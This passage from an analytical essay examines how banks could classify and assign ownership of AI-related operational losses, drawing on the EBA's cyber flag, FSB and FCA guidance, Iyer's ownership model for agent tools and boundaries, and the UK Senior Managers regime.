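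The EBA first tried to solve the problem with new categories. Its June 2024 draft put losses from cyber-attacks under external fraud and other cybersecurity losses under IT failures. Respondents objected that staff would struggle to separate the two, making banks' figures hard to compare. They also could not tell whether the definition covered denial-of-service attacks, since the attackers never get into the bank's systems. Some suggested a flag instead. In August 2025 the EBA dropped the cyber categories and added a flag for losses from cyber-attacks, including denial-of-service attacks.

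Suppose a bank suffers three attacks in a year. A thief steals data, costing the bank €400,000, a denial-of-service attack causes a €300,000 outage, and a vandal's malware makes the bank send €200,000 of payments twice. A cyber category within external fraud might capture only the first loss. The flag captures all three, totaling €900,000, and each loss keeps the event type that describes what happened.

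Other organisations can use the same label. ORX is adding a matching cyber flag to the loss data it collects from its members. The EBA expects banks to keep the flag consistent with the major incidents they report as "cybersecurity-related" under DORA, so a supervisor can compare the two sets of records. An AI flag would have no counterpart in the DORA reports, because the forms have no incident type for AI.

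Banks had appointed owners for cyber risk long before the cyber flag existed, and the flag itself did not assign one. Citicorp hired Steve Katz in 1995, after a hacker in Russia moved about $10 million out of customers' accounts, and the security profession generally regards him as the first chief information security officer. Since 2017, New York's financial regulator has required most of the firms it supervises to designate one. Banks evidently did not need a separate category in the Basel loss records before they would pay for a department to manage cyber risk, though they may have needed to think of it as a distinct risk.

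### What an AI flag could count

The EBA says the main purpose of flags is to identify events with common characteristics or causes, and AI failures fit that description. A flag would have let the model risk group find the bank assistant's loss in the records even though the bank had classified it as client mistreatment.

Deciding which losses to flag would be harder. If staff flag every loss that involved AI, a bank whose programmers and clerks use it all day might flag 700 of its 1,000 losses, most of them unrelated to any AI error. If they flag only losses that would not have happened without AI, they have to investigate each one, and they may disagree. A workable compromise would be to flag a loss when an AI system's output or action was itself what went wrong.

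The bank assistant meets that test, but a criminal's use of AI to clone a customer's voice does not, because the AI did what the criminal wanted. A bank would probably need a second flag for attackers' use of AI, since voice cloning calls for better identity checks, whereas the assistant needed better testing. The Binance theft might carry both flags, because the thieves used one of the company's own AI tools.

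A flag can lead to an owner indirectly. If a search finds ten losses of €180,000 each in a year, the board can compare the €1.8 million total with the €60,000 cost of a system that tests the assistant after every update. That is a good argument for buying the system, but someone has to run the search and present the result, and adding a flag doesn't assign anyone to do this.

Giving each event several categories would add little to what flags already do, and it would complicate the totals. If the bank placed the assistant's loss in three categories and a manager added them all up, the €180,000 would appear as €540,000. The European taxonomy avoids this by giving each loss one category for calculating totals and any number of flags for searching. Multiple categories are less of a problem in DORA reports, which supervisors use mainly to understand incidents.

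### Whether more categories mean fewer gaps

A more detailed list of categories would seem to leave fewer harms uncategorized. Some respondents told the EBA that its list needed more detail to be "future proofed" and proposed separate categories for disruption to data and storage, to external infrastructure, and to suppliers and their own suppliers.

More categories also create more boundaries for people to argue over. With *n* categories there are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so five categories have 10 boundaries, six have 15, and the 26 in the European taxonomy have 325. Most pairs are easy to tell apart, such as floods and bribery, but respondents found several that were not. The draft had separate categories for anti-competitive behaviour and improper market practices, and banks that conspired to manipulate a benchmark interest rate would have fitted both. Staff would also have struggled to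 tell improper marketing from poor sales service.

The EBA merged both pairs. It also rejected the request for separate supplier and infrastructure categories and put all system failures into one category. Its consultation is therefore evidence against the idea that adding categories reduces gaps, at least among people who have to apply the list.

A calculation shows when an extra category helps. Suppose a bank has 100 AI harms in a year. Under its five current categories, 5 harms fit none, 60 fit exactly one, and 35 fit several. Harms that fit one category always get an owner. The 5 that fit none have no owner, and neither do 7 of the 35 that fit several, because teams leave a fifth of those to one another. The bank has 12 harms without an owner in total.

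Now the bank adds a sixth category that covers every AI harm. The 5 harms that fitted no category now fit one, but the other 95 fit at least two. If teams still neglect a fifth of the harms that fit more than one category, 19 harms have no owner, up from 12. The new category reduces the total only if teams neglect less than about 13% of these overlapping harms (12 ÷ 95).

The bank could lower that rate by letting the AI team lead whenever the AI category applies. But it could have made a similar rule for the original five categories, which means much of the benefit would come from the rule. An AI category would be more useful where existing categories exclude AI. For example, a US bank that writes its own policy on generative AI can bring its chatbots back under review without waiting for regulators to change their model risk guidance.

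A separate AI category in official loss data would face a stronger version of the objection to the cyber category. The EBA refused to alter the seven event types because it wanted each to match a Basel event type exactly, so an AI category would have to sit inside one of them, although AI failures can belong to any of the seven. It would also distort the other figures. If banks moved voice-cloning fraud into it, recorded external fraud could fall while criminals were stealing more.

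### "Other" and classification by cause

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argued that the categories in an ideal classification system follow consistent principles, never overlap and cover everything. They knew of no working system that met all three requirements. They also wrote about residual categories, such as "other" and "not elsewhere classified", which hold whatever the designers did not foresee or think worth naming.

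One of their main examples was the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors and statisticians use to record illnesses and causes of death. Many of its groups end with two residual codes. "Other specified" means the doctor knows what the illness is but the list has no code for it. "Unspecified" means the record has too little information to choose a code.

Banks could use the same distinction. An entry marked "known, but no category fits" would suggest that the taxonomy lacks a category, and one marked "not yet known" would need more investigation. The European taxonomy allows neither label, and staff must pick the most relevant category even when they are unsure, so the bank assistant's loss looks as clearly classified as a robbery.

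If the "other" category were temporary, busy staff would be less able to leave awkward losses there. For example, the bank could require staff to reclassify every entry within 30 days. Somebody would have to review the entries, so this would work only if the bank also named an owner for them.

Classifying losses by cause would be more useful for deciding what to fix. It would group the bank assistant's loss with every other loss that followed an unchecked vendor update, including some unrelated to AI, so a manager could see how much one better check would save.

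If categories were based on cause, staff might have to move a loss from one category to another as their conclusions changed, because the cause is often the last thing a bank learns. Respondents to the EBA's consultation expected the same problem with categories based on intent. A separate field for causes would avoid most of this, because staff could update it without moving the loss. The field would have to accept several entries. The assistant failed because the vendor changed the model and because the bank did not check the change, so if the form allowed only one cause, staff would have a new argument about which team to involve.

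### A default owner for unclaimed incidents

Naming an owner for a harm can be simpler than changing the categories. A bank could rule that if no team accepts an AI incident within two working days, the operational risk function owns it until another team accepts it in writing. This works whether the harm fits no category, falls under an exclusion or fits several categories, because nobody has to classify it first.

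In the bank assistant case, the two days would have started only after the seven weeks in which nobody noticed the error, so the rule would have saved none of the €180,000. It would have helped afterwards, when the bank had paid its borrowers and five teams each had a reason to leave the next update to someone else.

A default owner can also become a catch-all, much like an "other" category. Suppose teams used to leave 15 of every 100 incidents unclaimed, but leave 30 once they know that the operational risk function will step in. If that function has the staff for only 20, the other 10 will be assigned to it but wait in a queue. The bank could discourage teams from leaving incidents unclaimed by letting the default owner assign the work to another team and charge the cost to the business unit that uses the system. The default owner would need enough authority to make a reluctant department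 pay.

### An owner for each use, or one team for all of them

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposed 12 practices for financial institutions. Six of them concern individual uses of AI at different stages, from choosing a system to monitoring it. The Bank of Japan (2026) announced the publication of the final version in October. The FSB describes the practices as a menu, not an international standard, so a bank can choose among them.

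Naming an owner for each use follows the same logic. For example, the head of digital services might own the customer assistant and have to test its answers about loan terms. Of the nine remedies, only this one would clearly have given somebody the job of looking for the error in advance.

The error cost about €3,700 a day. If the owner tested the assistant once a week and the vendor's update could arrive on any day, the error would last three and a half days on average and cost about €13,000, or about €26,000 if it lasted the full week. A daily test would limit the cost to about €3,700. These figures assume that the test includes a question about early repayment and that the owner acts on the result the same day.

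The owner also needs some power over the system, but not necessarily the power to repair it. The head of digital services cannot change the vendor's model, but she could stop the assistant from answering questions about charges and send borrowers to a page with the correct terms. If the bank lets her do this without a committee's approval, she has the power that matters most to borrowers.

This remedy fails for uses that nobody has listed, such as a chatbot that one branch adopted on its own. Adding a default owner would help in those cases.

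A central AI team could instead test every system. Its staff would know more about language models than the head of digital services does, but less about repayment charges. They might also have too much to do. If the bank has 300 uses of AI and each needs a test every month, it needs 3,600 tests a year. Ten testers who each complete one test per working day can do about 2,200 in a year of 220 working days, or 61% of the tests needed. It would be better for the central team to write the tests and tools and for each owner to run them. This resembles McKinsey's "1.5 line", and it works only if the bank writes down that the owner, not the central team, has to act on a bad result.

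### Owners for the points where systems meet

If each use of AI has its own owner, those owners may neglect the connections between their systems. Iyer's July 2026 proposal would assign owners to those connections and to other places that ordinary software teams tend to overlook.

| What somebody would own | Who | Warning sign | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that an AI agent can use | An owner for each tool or list of tools | The tool does something other than what its description promises | Disable the tool or keep it at an older version |
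| The sequence of actions an agent takes | The owner of the agent or workflow | An action outside the agent's permitted scope | Stop the run |
| The boundary where another system uses an AI's output | An owner whom both teams name | The outputs start to vary more | Reverse the change on both sides |
| The version of the model | The model's owner | Quality drifts | Return to an older version after checking who relies on it |
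| Changes that arrive without notice | A separate owner for changes | A detector notices a new model, prompt or tool | Freeze the system |

The last row suits the bank assistant well. Its owner could ask the assistant the same 50 questions every morning and investigate when an answer changed, so the owner would not need the vendor to announce an update.

The power to reverse a change on both sides can also help, because restoring an old model doesn't undo what others have done with the new one's output. Iyer describes a case in which one team goes back to an older model after an error, but another team has already updated records and sent messages based on the faulty output. If the vendor had restored its old model, 4,000 borrowers would still have had a promise from the bank, and somebody would still have had to decide whether to honour it.

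Iyer models hypothetical teams and scores each combination of team and failure scenario from 0 to 2 on detection, containment (limiting the damage) and escalation, which depends on whether the failure has a clear owner. Iyer calls a total of 2 or less out of 6 "Low". Neither conventional software teams nor teams that combine ordinary software with human-supervised AI had any Low totals, but teams that run autonomous AI had five. When Iyer gave those teams owners for tools, action sequences and boundaries, and changed nothing else, all five Low totals disappeared.

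That result follows largely from the scoring, which awards points for having an owner. In one of Iyer's examples, a model starts producing more variable outputs, and the system that receives them begins to fail. Nobody can detect the change directly (0), somebody can eventually reverse it by hand (1), and nobody owns the boundary (0), for a total of 1. Naming a clear owner raises the last score to 2 and the total to 3, which counts as "Medium". But detection still scores 0, so the new owner would have no more warning than anyone had before. The bank assistant could have had such an owner and still misinformed borrowers for seven weeks.

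Iyer's full proposal includes warning signs and powers as well as named owners, so the experiment that added only names tested its weakest version.

Iyer also surveyed three senior engineering managers, with a median of 15 years' management experience. Two worked with AI that assists people or needs their approval, and one released autonomous systems. Iyer asked whether they recognised the features of the three kinds of team and whether they had seen each failure or found it plausible. Of their 94 ratings, 90 were positive. All three managers gave exactly the same rating on only 11 of 33 items, although they agreed far more often on whether they recognised an item at all.

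Iyer presents the survey as a check that the scheme makes sense to practitioners, and three people are enough for a first check. They are too few to show how common the problem is, and a manager can find a failure plausible even if every boundary at their own workplace has an owner. Two of the three also wrote that they wanted receiving systems to handle variable AI outputs better but "do not see it happening". Their doubt is a useful warning about cost, since somebody would have to rebuild software that already works most of the time.

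The number of owners could also grow quickly. Twenty AI systems have 190 possible connections between them. If each system sends its output to two others, there are 40 connections to look after. A bank would have to start with the connections that can trigger money transfers or promises to customers.

### Accountable executives in the UK

The UK makes individual executives answer for parts of a financial firm. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map that shows how those responsibilities fit together. A bank must have a senior manager with overall responsibility for each of its activities, business areas and management functions. Regulators can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking a rule in his or her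 area.

The regime even has a residual category, the "other overall responsibility" function, for managers who are responsible for a business area but hold none of the other listed roles. On paper, therefore, every activity at a UK bank should have an executive responsible for it.

The bank assistant could still lack an owner among the executives. The head of retail banking is responsible for the loans, the chief operations officer for technology, and the chief risk officer for the risk function. Each could reasonably think the assistant's answers were another executive's responsibility. The map would settle the question if it named the assistant, but it may describe the business in much broader terms.

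In October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services*, which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision of firms and its schemes for testing AI. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that AI exposes an accountability gap among senior managers, and that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects of firms. His complaint is plausible, because the "reasonable steps" standard does not tell an executive whether to test a chatbot every day or every quarter. As a law firm partner, though, he may see more uncertainty than his clients do, since they come to him when they are unsure.

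The Bank of England and FSB officials whose views Alexander reported put overall accountability ahead of having a human in the loop. A human in the loop checks individual outputs and may become inattentive when the system is usually right, as Uber's operator did. An accountable executive decides whether to pay for testing and when to switch the system off. The officials' approach is a persuasive way to avoid making a junior reviewer the moral crumple zone, but it would have helped the bank's borrowers only if the executive had ordered a test.

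The case of TSB, a British bank, shows the reach and limits of the UK regime. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a sister company, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB managed the supplier adequately.

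Regulators can therefore hold an executive to account for a failure that involved a supplier. But the failure happened even though TSB had a named executive from the start, and the fine came five years later. Other executives may have become more careful with suppliers as a result, but one case cannot show whether they did.

### Evidence that any of this works

No published study appears to show that any of the nine remedies reduced losses from AI or helped banks detect errors sooner. The European flags are too new to have produced useful data, and none is specific to AI. Iyer's results come from a model. The FSB and the FCA describe practices they consider sound but do not measure what happened when firms adopted them.

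The nearest evidence is about risk management in general. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large US bank holding companies. Companies that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. This supports giving risk staff real authority, although careful companies may have chosen both strong risk management and safer loans. The study also does not show that naming an owner for a chatbot would help.

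Evidence of this kind is weak for the UK regime. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, most of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor this, and reports of better behaviour don't measure losses.

A large bank could produce better evidence cheaply, because it already logs when each event happened and when somebody discovered it. It could name owners for half of its AI uses, chosen at random, and a year later compare how long discovery took in each half. Counting errors alone could mislead the bank. Suppose owners find 30 errors that cost €5,000 each, and the bank records 10 errors that cost €40,000 each in the uses without owners. The uses with owners would look worse by count, but their errors would cost €150,000 in total, compared with €400,000 for the others.
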